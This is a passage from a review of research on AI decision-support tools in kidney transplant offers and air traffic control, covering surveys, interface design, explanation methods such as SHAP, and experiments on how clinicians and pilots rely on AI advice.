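The German results may not carry over to organ offers. These patients had time to talk things over at a clinic visit, but a patient who gets a call about a kidney at night has no time for that. The UK clinicians also said little about involving patients in the decision on an offer.

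Members of the public also want a human in charge. In *Should AI allocate livers for transplant?*, Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues (2023) surveyed 172 people in the UK. About 69% found it acceptable to use AI to allocate livers, but 87% wanted a transplant committee to be able to override it. In the same survey, 10.5% said they would be less likely to donate their organs if AI were involved. The researchers note that a fall in donation of that size would be serious, although people may not act as they say they would in a survey.

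*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) examines how people reason about who should get a kidney. Twenty Americans recruited online, most with no professional connection to transplantation, were asked to choose between pairs of imaginary patients. Thirteen thought AI could be useful for such decisions, and 17 urged caution and human oversight. Four changed their minds about what mattered while explaining their reasons, and six were unsure of their choices.

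One participant liked the idea that a computer could do the "cold math" and spare people the guilt. Relief from guilt benefits people who have to make these choices, but it could also give them a reason to follow a tool without checking it.

### What controllers say

In the *Air Traffic Control Decision Support Tool Design and Implementation Handbook*, Zingale and Woroch (2019) give guidelines for developers of tools for American controllers and traffic managers. They drew on published research, experiments with novices, and interviews with six volunteers from a series of FAA workshops that more than 400 people had attended. They acknowledge that there isn't much research on decision support tools in air traffic control.

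Their guidelines ask developers to make the recommended option stand out and to show how reliable it is and under what conditions it becomes less reliable. Users should be able to call up the reasons for a recommendation, and the display should always show whether the tool is working and in which mode.

The CODA project went further and designed an assistant that can take over some of a controller's tasks. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, describe its three modes:

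| Mode | What the assistant does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Monitors the traffic and gives information | Assigns every task |
| Proactive-Light | Proposes to take over a task | Approves or rejects the proposal |
| Proactive-Strong | Takes over a task and says so | Can veto this or take the task back |

Proactive-Light keeps a human in the loop, but Proactive-Strong, roughly level 6 on the scale by Parasuraman and his colleagues, doesn't in the strict sense.

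The project limits the damage by restricting which tasks the assistant can take on. It can never take over keeping aircraft apart, detecting or resolving conflicts, or handling emergencies. The limits depend on the purpose of a task as well as its type. For example, the assistant may help with a speed change that smooths the flow of traffic, but not with the same change if its purpose is to keep two aircraft apart.

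The assistant changes mode according to three measures: traffic, the number of pending tasks, and the controller's mental state, which it estimates from signals such as heart activity. Each gets a value of 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high) for the present and another for the near future. The score for each measure is a weighted average of the two:

score = (weight for now × current value) + (weight for later × predicted value)

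The highest of the three scores determines the mode. Suppose both weights are 0.5, the assistant moves up to Proactive-Light at 2.5, and it moves back down at 1.5. If traffic is medium now and the forecast is high, the score is 2.5, and the assistant starts to offer help once the score has stayed there long enough. If the forecast then drops to medium, the score falls to 2, but the mode stays the same. The gap between the two thresholds stops the assistant from switching back and forth. The assistant can't enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state.

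On the screen, each flight or task is a card in one of two columns, one for the controller and one for the assistant, CODA. When CODA proposes to take a task, the card sits between the columns until the controller decides. Controllers can see who is responsible for what without remembering it. The designers dropped a third column, for unassigned tasks, after controllers questioned it.

Eight experienced controllers, three student controllers and two engineering students took part in the three workshops behind this design. Only two controllers attended the last workshop, where many of the most specific requests came up. They said that five seconds to veto a takeover was much too short, and that 10 or 15 would be better. They also wanted to be able to take a task back until the assistant had started on it. These requests are sensible, but another pair might have chosen different numbers. Veyrié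 and colleagues present the workshops as a way to find requirements and don't claim that the design improves performance.

### When the output appears

If a surgeon may refuse an offer within seconds of being woken, a prediction that appears halfway through the phone call is too late. One option is to send the same prediction to the surgeon and the coordinator as soon as the offer arrives. This would also make it harder for the coordinator to present only one side of the case.

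The drawback is that the surgeon sees the tool's answer before forming an opinion and may go along with it. A designer could ask for the surgeon's view first, but in the studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, clinicians answered first and often stuck to wrong answers. The interviews can't show which order is better.

Before any offer arrives, a surgeon and a patient could use the tool together to discuss and plan which kinds of kidney the patient should accept. This fits the German patients' wish to see the same screen as their doctor. When an offer comes at 3 am, the surgeon could compare it with the plan instead of starting from scratch. The plan would need regular updates, because a patient who could safely wait when it was made may be much sicker months later.

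To find the right moment, developers need to know how the work is done. *Teaming Transplant Professionals and Artificial Intelligence Tools to Reduce Kidney Discard* comes from the same Missouri kidney project as the interviews by Threlkeld and colleagues. For it, Canfield, Dagli and colleagues consulted 39 people, including transplant centre staff, organ procurement staff and patients. The researchers mapped the steps a centre goes through before it accepts a kidney and marked two decision points where AI could help. Their trial model matched past decisions with 96% accuracy, but that figure doesn't show whether a prediction at either point would change what a surgeon does.

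At the last CODA workshop, controllers asked for five or six minutes' warning of mode changes, which alter who does what, because they plan roughly that far ahead. They found three minutes uncomfortably short. But an earlier warning relies more on predicted traffic, so it will be wrong more often, and a controller might plan around help that doesn't come.

### A number or a recommendation

If the software gives a probability, such as a 64% chance that a kidney will still be working in five years, the surgeon has to decide whether that is good enough. A recommendation to accept the kidney saves time, but someone has to build a standard for "good enough" into the software.

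The interviews by Keswani and colleagues show how hard it is to do this for allocation. Many participants thought that patients with dependants should get some priority, but some of them cared only about whether a patient had any, not how many. Suppose a tool gives one point for each year of life a patient would gain and five for each dependant. A patient with 10 years to gain and two dependants scores 20, and a patient with 14 years to gain and one dependant scores 19, so the tool recommends the first. If having any dependants is worth five points in total, the scores are 15 and 19, and the tool recommends the second. Both versions use the same factors, and a user who saw only the recommendation wouldn't know which version the developers had chosen.

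Designers also need to consider what the tool should predict for each user. UK clinicians said they were more likely to refuse an organ if another centre had refused it. Showing a surgeon that "90% of centres would decline this heart" could have the same effect. A prediction of how the patient would do with and without the organ is probably safer for the surgeon. The predicted chance of acceptance is more useful to the staff who have to find a centre to accept the organ.

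In air traffic, Zingale and Woroch advise giving a single recommendation when the tool is reliable and several when it isn't, so that users can weigh the alternatives. They also advise giving "fewer, more reliable" recommendations when users are busy. The two rules conflict when a busy user has an unreliable tool, which might easily happen during a storm. In the experiments with novices, people did worst in this situation. A developer can't make a weather forecast more reliable just because the traffic manager is busy. It may be better for the tool to make no recommendation and show only the weather and traffic data.

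The handbook's threshold for giving a recommendation is 70% reliability, a figure that comes largely from research on alerts. It is a useful rough guide but a poor rule to apply everywhere. If controllers are already right 80% of the time, a tool that is right 70% of the time helps only if they can tell when to follow it. A warning can also be useful even when it is usually wrong, as in the reserve crew example.

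### How to show uncertainty

Zingale and Woroch suggest using colours or partly filled bars to show how reliable a recommendation is. They cite a study by Wiegmann in which people used a tool that was right 80% of the time, but did not know that figure. Some participants accepted 95% of its answers. Others accepted about 82%, apparently trying to match the tool's success rate, and did worse.

If the advice is right 80% of the time, there are two possible answers, and people choose at random which advice to reject, then people who accept 95% of the advice will be right 77% of the time (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20). Those who accept 82% will be right about 69% of the time.

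Knowing when a tool tends to fail is more useful to users than knowing how reliable it is overall. The handbook uses this study to argue for telling users how reliable a tool is, but the second group had more or less worked out the success rate, and knowing it didn't help them. A bare "80% reliable" on the screen might even encourage people to reject one answer in five. In one of the experiments with novices, the tool used two methods for rerouting flights, and each worked better for flights in one direction. Participants who had learned this made better use of the tool than those who hadn't.

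The Route Availability Planning Tool, an American tool for managing departures in bad weather, uses a weather system that scores the accuracy of its own recent 30-, 60- and 120-minute forecasts. Some traffic managers keep these scores on the screen to decide how far to trust the current forecast. A kidney tool couldn't show such recent scores for its five-year predictions.

A transplant tool could instead show which information is missing or doubtful. The UK clinicians complained mostly about this, and a probability with an interval can hide it. If the model has used a typical value because the biopsy result is missing, the screen should show that next to the estimate. It could also show whether an entry comes from a summary form or the full report. The surgeon would then know what to ask for in the next phone call.

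### How much to explain

In 31 of the 36 German interviews, participants wanted to know more about how the tool arrives at its recommendations. In the British survey, respondents divided 100 points among five qualities of a decision-maker, and interpretability came fourth, behind accuracy, impartiality and consistency. Differences between the studies explain some of the apparent conflict. The German patients didn't have to give anything up for an explanation, while the British respondents had to take points away from accuracy. The survey also concerned a liver allocation system, not the respondents' own treatment.

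A surgeon with 30 minutes to answer can't study a full account of a model, and a controller has even less time. One controller at the last CODA workshop said, "You don't want to lose time by checking." The CODA designers responded with two levels of explanation. A short message appears whenever a task changes hands, and the controller can open a panel for more. The messages cover what changed, which flight it affects, why now, what happens next, and what the controller can do about it, but not how the model works internally.

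The same approach could suit an organ offer. The first screen might show the estimate, the two or three facts that affected it most, any missing test results and the deadline, with everything else one tap away. One risk is that whoever decides what goes on the first screen would have some of the influence that coordinators now have when they summarise an offer.

Longer explanations can come at other times. Zingale and Woroch want training to include hands-on practice and cover a tool's logic, its reliability and what to do when it fails. Zingale and other colleagues reviewed existing courses for traffic managers and found that the materials usually left out reliability. For patients, Sassi and colleagues propose a leaflet like the one in a box of medicine. It would cover the tool's purpose, its data, its limits, how well it works for different groups of patients, and who is accountable for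 the decision. A patient could read it on joining the waiting list, long before any offer.

People who say they want explanations may not use them. A patient may never read the leaflet, and a controller may never open the details panel. Developers can log how often users open an explanation and whether they decide differently afterwards, but experiments are needed to test whether explanations improve controllers' decisions.

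### How to record an override

An override is useful evidence about a tool only if the record shows what the tool recommended, what information it had at the time, and why the person disagreed. In CODA, a controller might take a task back because a pilot hasn't yet confirmed an instruction, or because the controller is deliberately delaying a flight to keep options open. The assistant may not have either piece of information. Without a recorded reason, a developer reading the log might conclude that the controller or the tool had made a mistake.

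People remember their reasons best when they make a decision, but that is also when they are busiest. Choosing from a short list of common reasons, with room for a comment, would take only a few seconds. In the UK, the coordinator is already on the phone with the surgeon and could fill it in. Controllers also asked for a CODA symbol next to any value the assistant had changed, so they could tell its changes from their own.

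How an organisation uses the record can change the decisions people make. One UK coordinator said that after their centre began regular meetings to review offers, it became more willing to accept organs, because people knew they might have to explain a refusal. If a centre reviewed only cases where a surgeon overrode the tool, surgeons would have a reason to follow it even when they had doubts. Also reviewing some cases where they followed it would reduce that pressure and might reveal errors that nobody caught.

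An organ that is never transplanted has no outcome, so a transplant centre that counted only overrides with known bad results would mostly fault surgeons who accepted an organ against the tool's advice. This could encourage the refusals that the tool was supposed to reduce.

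## Experiments with controllers, pilots and dispatchers

Researchers test decision support in aviation by having professionals work through simulated cases with different versions of the same software. These experiments are usually small because controllers and airline pilots are hard to recruit, so one or two people choosing differently can change a result.

### When the computer suggests a route

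In an early experiment, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots software for rerouting an aircraft around bad weather. The pilots had an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each of three versions:

- **Sketching:** the pilot drew a route point by point, and the computer worked out the fuel, arrival times and best altitudes.
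- **Constraints:** the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- **Automatic:** the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem, without being asked.

Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order. In the first, a line of thunderstorms blocked a flight heading east from Portland, and all 30 pilots flew north of the storms. Of the 20 pilots who could get a route from the computer, 18 flew the one it proposed. Only two of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes chose that route, and six stayed further from the storms.

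The difference seems to come from how the sketching pilots had to work. They built the route one leg at a time, and at one point had to choose between turning towards the destination and continuing past the storm. To decide, they zoomed in on the map and saw how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Several then asked what would happen if the storm moved further than predicted. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on a national map, saw that it missed the storm, and accepted it.

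Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" too shallow a label for this, because it doesn't explain how the software changed what the pilots thought about. They also admit they hadn't expected the result. When they designed the case, they too had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

Nine out of ten pilots accepted the route, whether they had to ask for it or got it automatically. So making people request advice didn't lead them to examine it more closely, at least in this case.

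The second case shows a benefit of the computer's help. The storm looked smaller to the south, but that side had headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map. Only one pilot in the constraints group went south, and nobody in the automatic group did.

In the third case, the researchers chose a situation in which the computer would give poor advice. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it suggested passing between two severe storms that could grow and merge. The software treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not allow for this risk, which an experienced pilot might recognize. The researchers predicted that some pilots in the automatic group would take this route because it was the first one they saw.

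The first case makes this prediction plausible, but the computer's route was reasonable, so accepting it wasn't a mistake. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1997 study by Smith and others as one of the studies in which recommendations led people to rely on a system too much. That study also compared three versions of a flight-planning tool with increasing levels of automation.

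*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* describes an identical experiment with 27 dispatchers, who do this kind of planning every day. Both experiments tested one person at a time, but on a real flight the captain, the first officer and the dispatcher might each notice something the others had missed.

### Explaining a predicted delay

If a suggestion stops people from looking at the details, an explanation might make them look again. The European research project ARTIMATION tested explanations with air traffic controllers. One part of the project covered predictions of take-off time delay from models too complex for a controller to read directly. The researchers used three methods that explain a prediction after the model has made it.

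SHAP, one of the best-known methods of this kind, divides a predicted delay among the facts behind it. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out what a group has earned together. Suppose a model uses only two facts about a flight, and typical values stand in for any fact that is left out:

| Facts given to the model | Predicted delay |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 minutes |
| Late inbound aircraft | 22 minutes |
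| Storm | 16 minutes |
| Both | 40 minutes |

The predicted delay for this flight is 40 minutes, which is 30 more than for a typical flight. If the late aircraft is added first, it adds 12 minutes (from 10 to 22) and the storm adds 18 (from 22 to 40). If the storm is added first, it adds 6 minutes and the late aircraft adds 24. SHAP averages each factor's contribution over both orders, so it attributes 18 of the 30 extra minutes to the late aircraft and 12 to the storm.

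A dispatcher could easily misread "Storm: 12 minutes" as meaning that avoiding the storm would save 12 minutes. Replacing the storm with typical weather lowers the model's prediction from 40 minutes to 22, a drop of 18 minutes. SHAP attributes only 12 minutes to the storm because the two problems make each other worse, and it splits that extra delay between them. The 18 minutes describes only how the model behaves, and the real delay might change by a different amount.

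LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the flight, runs them through the model, and fits a simple formula to the predictions, giving most weight to the copies closest to the real flight. LIME and SHAP can break down the same prediction differently, and neither is necessarily wrong.

The ARTIMATION researchers used a numerical test to show that the explanations reflected the model's behaviour well. Controllers then evaluated the explanations. They preferred one designed around the user's needs and found it more usable.

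These tests measure different things. A list of 20 factors with exact minutes could match the model perfectly but be useless to a busy controller, while a short, clear explanation could be popular despite omitting the deciding factor.

Neither test shows whether controllers can spot a bad prediction. If the model uses an outdated arrival time for the inbound aircraft, a faithful explanation will still attribute 18 minutes of delay to the late aircraft. A controller who knows the aircraft has already landed could spot the error from that line, which is probably the best argument for showing the breakdown. To test this, researchers would have to include some predictions based on wrong data and count how many the controllers catch.

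### A heat map or a plain answer

ARTIMATION also tested explanations for a more urgent task, in which two or more aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control* (Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 11 experts and 10 students at a French training school. Most of the experts were instructors, and the students were about to start work at a control centre.

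A genetic algorithm searched for solutions to each conflict. It started with many possible sets of flight paths and scored them on how long any conflict lasted, how far the aircraft had to fly and how many turns they made. It kept mostly the best sets, altered and combined them, and repeated the process.

Participants saw the result in two forms. The "black box" display showed only the chosen solution, with instructions for each turn. The heat map also showed the alternatives the algorithm had tried. Green areas marked changes of course that kept aircraft more than seven nautical miles apart, and red areas marked those that didn't. A controller could use the heat map to check, for example, whether an aircraft could turn left instead of right.

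The researchers measured mental workload with a headset of eight electrodes. Harder mental work tends to increase slow "theta" waves at the front of the brain and reduce "alpha" waves further back, so they divided theta by alpha. The ratio was lower with the heat map (p = 0.034). The drop was small compared with the differences between people, and the choice of display accounted for only about 1.6% of all the variation in the ratio. Each participant completed only one scored scenario per display, after a warm-up.

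Students were more willing than experts to use the tool and expected it to help them more in their work, whichever display they saw. But the heat map explanation had almost the same effect on workload in both groups. The students were 19 years younger on average, so their enthusiasm may have been due as much to age as to inexperience.

Cartocci and colleagues suggest that such displays could lead to fewer errors and faster decisions, but acknowledge that they measured neither. Workload may have been lower because the heat map made the solution easier to check, or because controllers stopped checking it. Only a record of what the controllers decided could distinguish between these explanations.

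### Two papers that disagree

Cartocci and colleagues also report that participants were more willing to use the tool with the heat map than without it (p = 0.048). But in a slightly earlier ARTIMATION paper, *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.033). The black box was also more acceptable than a storyboard that showed the solution step by step.

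Both papers describe groups with the same ages and jobs, so the participants were apparently the same 21 people. Both results also come from the same two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking its interface. Cartocci and colleagues don't explain the reversal.

The published averages are inconclusive. On the first statement, Hurter and colleagues report an average of 3.22 out of 5 for the black box and 2.23 for the heat map. Nine whole-number answers can average 3.22, but 21 can't, because the nearest possible values are 3.19 and 3.24. Nearly all the other averages in their tables also fit nine answers, so the tables may cover only some of the participants.

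In the interviews, all 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred the black box. They found it quicker to understand, and some worried that the heat map would hide important information on the radar screen. The 2025 paper therefore does not show that controllers want heat maps.

The researchers also compared activity on the left and right sides of the front of the brain, which they treat as a sign of whether someone is drawn to something or wants to avoid it. On this measure, experts leaned towards the storyboard, although they had said they preferred the black box. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.088), so it could easily be noise. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the brain signals capture an instant reaction and the questionnaires a more considered one.

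The researchers advise leaving out explanations when a controller has to decide quickly, and using them for training, planning and reviewing past decisions. That fits what the controllers told them, but it's based on opinions. In each scenario, participants watched the traffic for 45 seconds, studied the proposed solution for up to a minute, and then drew their own. The researchers report whether participants agreed with the computer's solution, but not how safe or efficient the drawn solutions were.

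### Advice in the controller's own style

According to Hurter and colleagues, when the computer's solution didn't match their own, experts tended to assume that theirs was better, while students more often began to doubt themselves. One controller was reluctant to accept someone else's solution because it might be hard to recover if something went wrong.

Several participants wanted an AI tool that would learn how they work. Controllers do seem to have individual styles. Hurter and colleagues describe Westin's review of an earlier project, in which controllers' solutions were more consistent with their own past choices than with those of other controllers.

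The European project MAHALO varied how closely the AI's solutions matched the controller's own style and, separately, how openly the AI explained them. Varying the two separately makes it possible to tell which one made a difference, since a controller may accept a familiar solution without reading the explanation.

Advice that matches a controller's style should be easier to accept, but it could also be less useful, because the tool would repeat the controller's mistakes. If a controller habitually turns aircraft earlier than necessary, a tool that has learned from that controller will recommend early turns too. The controller will readily accept them, and the aircraft will keep flying further than they need to.

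A tool could instead follow the controller's style when several solutions are about equally good, and depart from it when another solution is clearly better. It would then need to explain only the departures. Work by Fennedy and others, cited by Cartocci and colleagues, is consistent with this. Controllers found explanations most valuable when the advice conflicted with their own judgement or when they had to document a decision, and often found them unnecessary when they already agreed.

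### Helping before the emergency

Zhang and colleagues tried to change when pilots get help with diversions, in which a flight can't reach its destination and the pilots have to choose another airport. During normal flight, pilots already think about where they would divert if something went wrong. A tool that appears only in the emergency, with an answer ready, makes no use of that planning.

The researchers recruited 32 professional pilots, nearly all of them first officers, and tested them one at a time in a desktop simulator of an Airbus A320. A tablet showed a map and a table of nearby airports, with the weather, runways and remaining fuel for each. Eight pilots used each of four versions:

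| Version | During normal flight | In the emergency | Chose Hanover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Nothing | Map and table only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Ranked airports, with up to three recommended | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | Table with possible problems highlighted | Highlights adjusted to the emergency | 4 of 8 |
| Both | Table with possible problems highlighted | Ranked airports, with up to three recommended | 3 of 8 |

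The last column refers to a case in which the tool's first choice was poor. An hour before landing at Hamburg, the pilots learned that a power cut had closed the airport. The tool recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But every other flight to Hamburg would also need somewhere to land, and in the real event behind this case, Hanover had filled up. The tool didn't take traffic into account, and the pilots knew that it considered only what was in the table. The researchers told pilots who asked about traffic that Hanover was running out of space.

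Recommendations seem to have made pilots less likely to think of this. The researchers used a one-sided test, which checks for an effect in only one direction, and report p = 0.02 for the difference from the basic version. A two-sided test gives about 0.04. With eight pilots in each group, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the relative risk runs from 0.92 to 39.

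The evidence that continuous support is safer than recommendations is much weaker. The same one-sided test gives p = 0.30 for those two groups and p = 0.16 for recommendations alone compared with the combined version, so both differences could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues present the combination as a way to show recommendations with less over-reliance, which is reasonable to test further but not yet established.

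Their recordings of pilots thinking aloud give some support to the idea. Only two pilots in the recommendations group avoided Hanover, and both had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options first. Similarly, the sketching pilots in the 1994 experiment noticed the problem because they had to build a plan themselves.

### How much time the tool saved

After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided faster than those with the basic version. The average difference was 85 seconds with recommendations (not significant at the 5% level), 99 seconds with continuous support and 119 seconds with both.

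When a passenger had a suspected heart attack, pilots were 82 seconds faster with the combined version than with recommendations alone (p = 0.073), but they were about as fast with the basic version as with recommendations or continuous support alone. Most pilots checked the nearest airport, which they didn't need AI to do. After the Hamburg closure, pilots were under no time pressure and took about equally long with each version.

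Perhaps surprisingly, recommendations alone were no faster than continuous support. Zhang and colleagues think pilots used the time they saved to check the recommendation. With continuous support, many had picked an airport before the passenger fell ill, and the combined version then confirmed their choice.

The comparison slightly favours continuous support, though, because the clock started only when the pilot called up the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so time spent studying the table beforehand didn't count. Leaving that time out may be fair, since pilots usually have time to spare while cruising. But each scenario began only a couple of minutes before the emergency, and the pilots knew something was about to happen. On an ordinary three-hour flight, they might stop looking at the tablet after 20 minutes.

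Preparation also helped pilots less when the emergency wasn't the one they had planned for. They had mostly prepared for a quick landing, so their plans didn't help much when Hamburg closed. After the engine failure, they spent several minutes dealing with it, and by then the aircraft was somewhere else.

### Liking a tool and relying on it well

In the interviews, 17 pilots liked recommendations or asked for them, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Nobody objected to the coloured highlights, which seemed less patronising than the recommendations.

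The highlights still influenced some decisions for the wrong reason. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, including the one at Berlin, although Berlin would have been a good choice. Pilots with the basic version saw the same runway data and dismissed it as unimportant. One pilot with continuous support also knew the runway was fine, but said the red had made him look at Hanover. Half of the pilots with continuous support went to Hanover, although the tool never recommended it.

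People can like a tool even when its advice misleads them. A questionnaire can measure acceptance, but researchers need to know which advice was good to measure appropriate reliance.

Over-reliance can be measured only if some of the advice is bad. Layton and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each included a case designed to produce bad advice. Neither ARTIMATION paper on traffic conflicts describes deliberately unsafe solutions. Some experts disagreed with the computer, but the researchers didn't establish whether the experts were right, so the disagreements could have been sensible corrections or needless rejections.

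Testing whether people follow bad advice blindly also requires a comparison group that works without the advice. When a passenger had a heart attack, the tool recommended Casablanca. Four other pilots had discussed this case beforehand and said they would rather stay in Europe, so the researchers expected resistance, but 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca. Seven of the eight pilots with the basic version, which gave no recommendation, also chose it, so the result isn't evidence of blind obedience. Casablanca was about ten minutes closer, and they thought that mattered more than staying in Europe.

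Researchers also need cases with good advice, or they will see only the harm a tool can do. After the engine failure, the tool recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle. All eight pilots in the recommendations group went there, compared with seven of the eight in the basic group. If Charles de Gaulle counts as the right answer, good advice corrected one decision in eight. The bad advice about Hanover spoiled five in eight. If *w* is the share of cases in which the advice is bad, recommendations improve the decisions overall when

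(1 − *w*) × 1/8 > *w* × 5/8

which means that *w* must be below 1/6. The exact figure means very little with so few pilots, and it ignores the time saved. It also assumes that these two cases are typical, when the researchers designed the first to be easy and the second to be misleading. But it does show why a tool that is right 80% of the time could make a skilled pilot's decisions worse.

A good tool probably gives poor advice much less often than the tools in these experiments, which gave it in one case out of three or four. People might check a tool less when it has usually been right, and so miss a larger share of its errors. Tests with frequent bad advice could therefore underestimate over-reliance, at least among people who have used a tool for months.

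Rare events cause the opposite problem. In the European project SafeOPS, controllers received predictions of abandoned landings, in which an aircraft breaks off its approach and climbs away. Suppose this happens on three approaches in a thousand, and a model predicts two of them but also raises ten false alarms, so that only two of its 12 warnings are right. If researchers include many more abandoned landings in a simulation to save time, the warnings will seem far more reliable than they would be at an airport. Controllers may then readily leave extra space between aircraft for each warning, without seeing how many take-offs the false alarms would delay.

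People can also learn from a tool's mistakes, but a single session may not reveal this learning. The Hamburg closure was the last of the three cases, so the experiment can't show whether a pilot caught out by Hanover would ask about the traffic next time.

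## Experiments with transplant decisions

In the flight simulations, researchers could usually say which airport was the better choice. Experiments with organ offers rarely have such an answer, because no transplant follows the simulated decision. Most measure other things, such as whether clinicians agree with each other, how fast they decide, or whether they make the same choice as the hospital that got the real offer.

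### Showing surgeons what waiting would mean

A surgeon who refuses a kidney risks that a better one won't come in time. In *An experiment on the impact of predictive analytics on kidney offers acceptance* (*American Journal of Transplantation*, 2023), McCulloh, Stewart and colleagues tested whether it helps to quantify that risk. They showed simulated offers to 53 kidney transplant professionals and varied the information displayed with each one.

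The display could include predictions of how long the patient would wait for a better offer and how likely the patient was to die before it came. Slides from *Transplant Decision Making Tools* (2023), an Organ Donation and Transplantation Alliance webinar on the same project, define a better offer as a kidney with a KDPI below 30%. Suppose the kidney on offer has a KDPI of 70%. Refusing it looks reasonable if the display predicts a better offer within two months and a 1% risk of death before then, but much worse if it predicts a three-year wait and a 20% risk.

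Participants agreed with each other more and felt more confident when they saw the predictions. A graph of the patient's risk of death after accepting or refusing the organ sped up their decisions but did not change them. Participants also agreed more and felt more confident when the display showed the risk as a loss (say, a 12% chance of dying) rather than as a gain (an 88% chance of surviving).

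More agreement doesn't mean better decisions. If ten surgeons are split five to five over a kidney and a prediction leads nine of them to refuse it, they agree more, but four more of them are wrong if the kidney was a good one for that patient. The wording result is also a reason for caution, because 12% dying and 88% surviving are the same fact, so any extra confidence came from the phrasing.

The webinar slides make the stronger claim that the predictions improved decisions to accept in hard cases and to reject in easier ones, "reducing error rate". They give no acceptance rates and don't define an error. They also attribute part of this improvement to the mortality graph, which is hard to reconcile with the article's finding that the graph had no effect on the decision. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that such predictions affect agreement, confidence and speed, but it doesn't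 establish that clinicians accepted more kidneys or that they accepted the right ones.

Fewer than half of the participants were surgeons. The slides list 21 surgeons, four kidney physicians, 25 coordinators or administrators and five others (a total of 55, not 53). McCulloh was also the chief data scientist at Accenture Federal Services, which helped develop the tool, so an independent repeat would be useful.

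### Betting on basketball

The Missouri group behind the kidney project of Canfield and colleagues began its experiments with a task unrelated to medicine. In *Knowing When to Pass*, published in *Human Factors*, Elder and colleagues (2022) asked people to decide whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with pay that depended on how well they did. Some participants got advice from a highly reliable AI tool, some from a less reliable one, and some got none. The study was about risky decisions in general and didn't test clinicians on clinical work.

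Elder and colleagues separated two aspects of performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well someone tells the games their team will win from the ones it will lose. Response bias, written c, is how willing they are to bet at all. If H is the share of winning games they bet on, F is the share of losing games they bet on, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

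c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Someone who bets on 70% of the winners and 30% of the losers has a d′ of 1.05 and a c of 0. If good advice moves them to 80% and 20%, d′ rises to 1.68 and c stays at 0, which means they are choosing better without becoming bolder or more cautious.

That is roughly what happened. Participants with the highly reliable tool were more accurate and had higher sensitivity, but their response bias did not change. They more often followed its advice not to bet, but followed its advice to bet about as often as before. The tool mainly helped people decide when not to bet. Participants also gave its advice too little weight.

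If surgeons reacted the same way, a reliable tool would do more to help them refuse kidneys than to make them accept ones they now turn down. But the experiment's pay scheme rewarded risk-taking, so participants may have needed the most help with holding back. Surgeons whose programmes are held accountable for graft survival already have reasons to hold back, so the effect could easily be different, or even reversed, with kidneys.

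The group later considered another stand-in task, in which people match used cars to customers with the help of an AI prediction (Canfield, 2023, *AI in Kidney Acceptance Research Update Webinar*). Like a kidney offer, it involves a table of facts, an outcome that a model can predict and some room for personal preference. Such tasks can be good for studying how people react to advice, but they can't show what a transplant surgeon will do with it.

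### A simulator for organ offers

SimUNet, a web-based copy of DonorNet, comes much closer to the real decision. The United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS) built it so that researchers could send clinicians hypothetical offers. In a conference summary, *Enhancing Kidney Allograft Decision Making*, Mansy, Case and colleagues (2020) describe an offer simulation at a single centre that they hoped would make decisions there more consistent.

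Researchers now plan to use SimUNet for other organs. The protocol *Implementing the Lung Donor (LUNDON) acceptability score in U.S. donor management* describes an experiment with 60 staff from organ procurement organisations and 60 lung transplant providers to test whether a score for donor lungs changes their decisions. According to the protocol, national studies of kidney offers have shown that SimUNet is realistic.

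It is probably realistic as software, but the British surgeons whom Jenkins and colleagues interviewed said their decisions depended on how tired they were and whether intensive care had a free bed. A surgeon working through simulated offers at a desk in the afternoon has neither problem. Researchers could check how much this matters by giving surgeons disguised versions of offers they had received months earlier and counting how often they make the same choice.

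The Missouri group has spent several years preparing a SimUNet trial of its own AI models. Missouri S&T's *WTC 2025* (2025), a project blog, gives September 2025 as the starting date in one entry and 2026 in another. Getahun, Babaee and colleagues, in *The Influence of AI Support on Surgeons’ Decision-Making in Kidney Transplant Cases*, describe the trial as under way. Surgeons review donor cases in three conditions:

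- The AI score appears before the surgeon decides.
- The AI score appears after the surgeon has made a first decision, as a second opinion.
- There is no AI score.

The conference abstract contains no results from the trial. Based on preliminary work, the researchers expect surgeons to perform best when they see the score after giving their own answer, and to be fastest when they see it before. If so, designers would have to choose between speed and quality. However, surgeons in the second-opinion condition may do worse than expected if they stick to their first answers, as many clinicians did in Campagner and colleagues' data. The trial compares the two orders directly, so it should be able to settle this, at least for simulated offers.

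The scoring is more worrying. Getahun and colleagues plan to measure how well the surgeons' choices match real transplant decisions and outcomes. If hospitals were wrong to refuse four of 20 real offers, a surgeon who judged all 20 correctly would match only 16 of the hospitals' decisions, while one who repeated their mistakes would match all 20.

The AI could make this worse. Canfield's webinar describes one of the group's models as a neural network trained to predict centres' decisions, and surgeons who follow such a model will match the recorded decisions more closely whether or not they are choosing better. Real outcomes are a better test, but they exist only for kidneys that were transplanted.

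### Doctors against known outcomes

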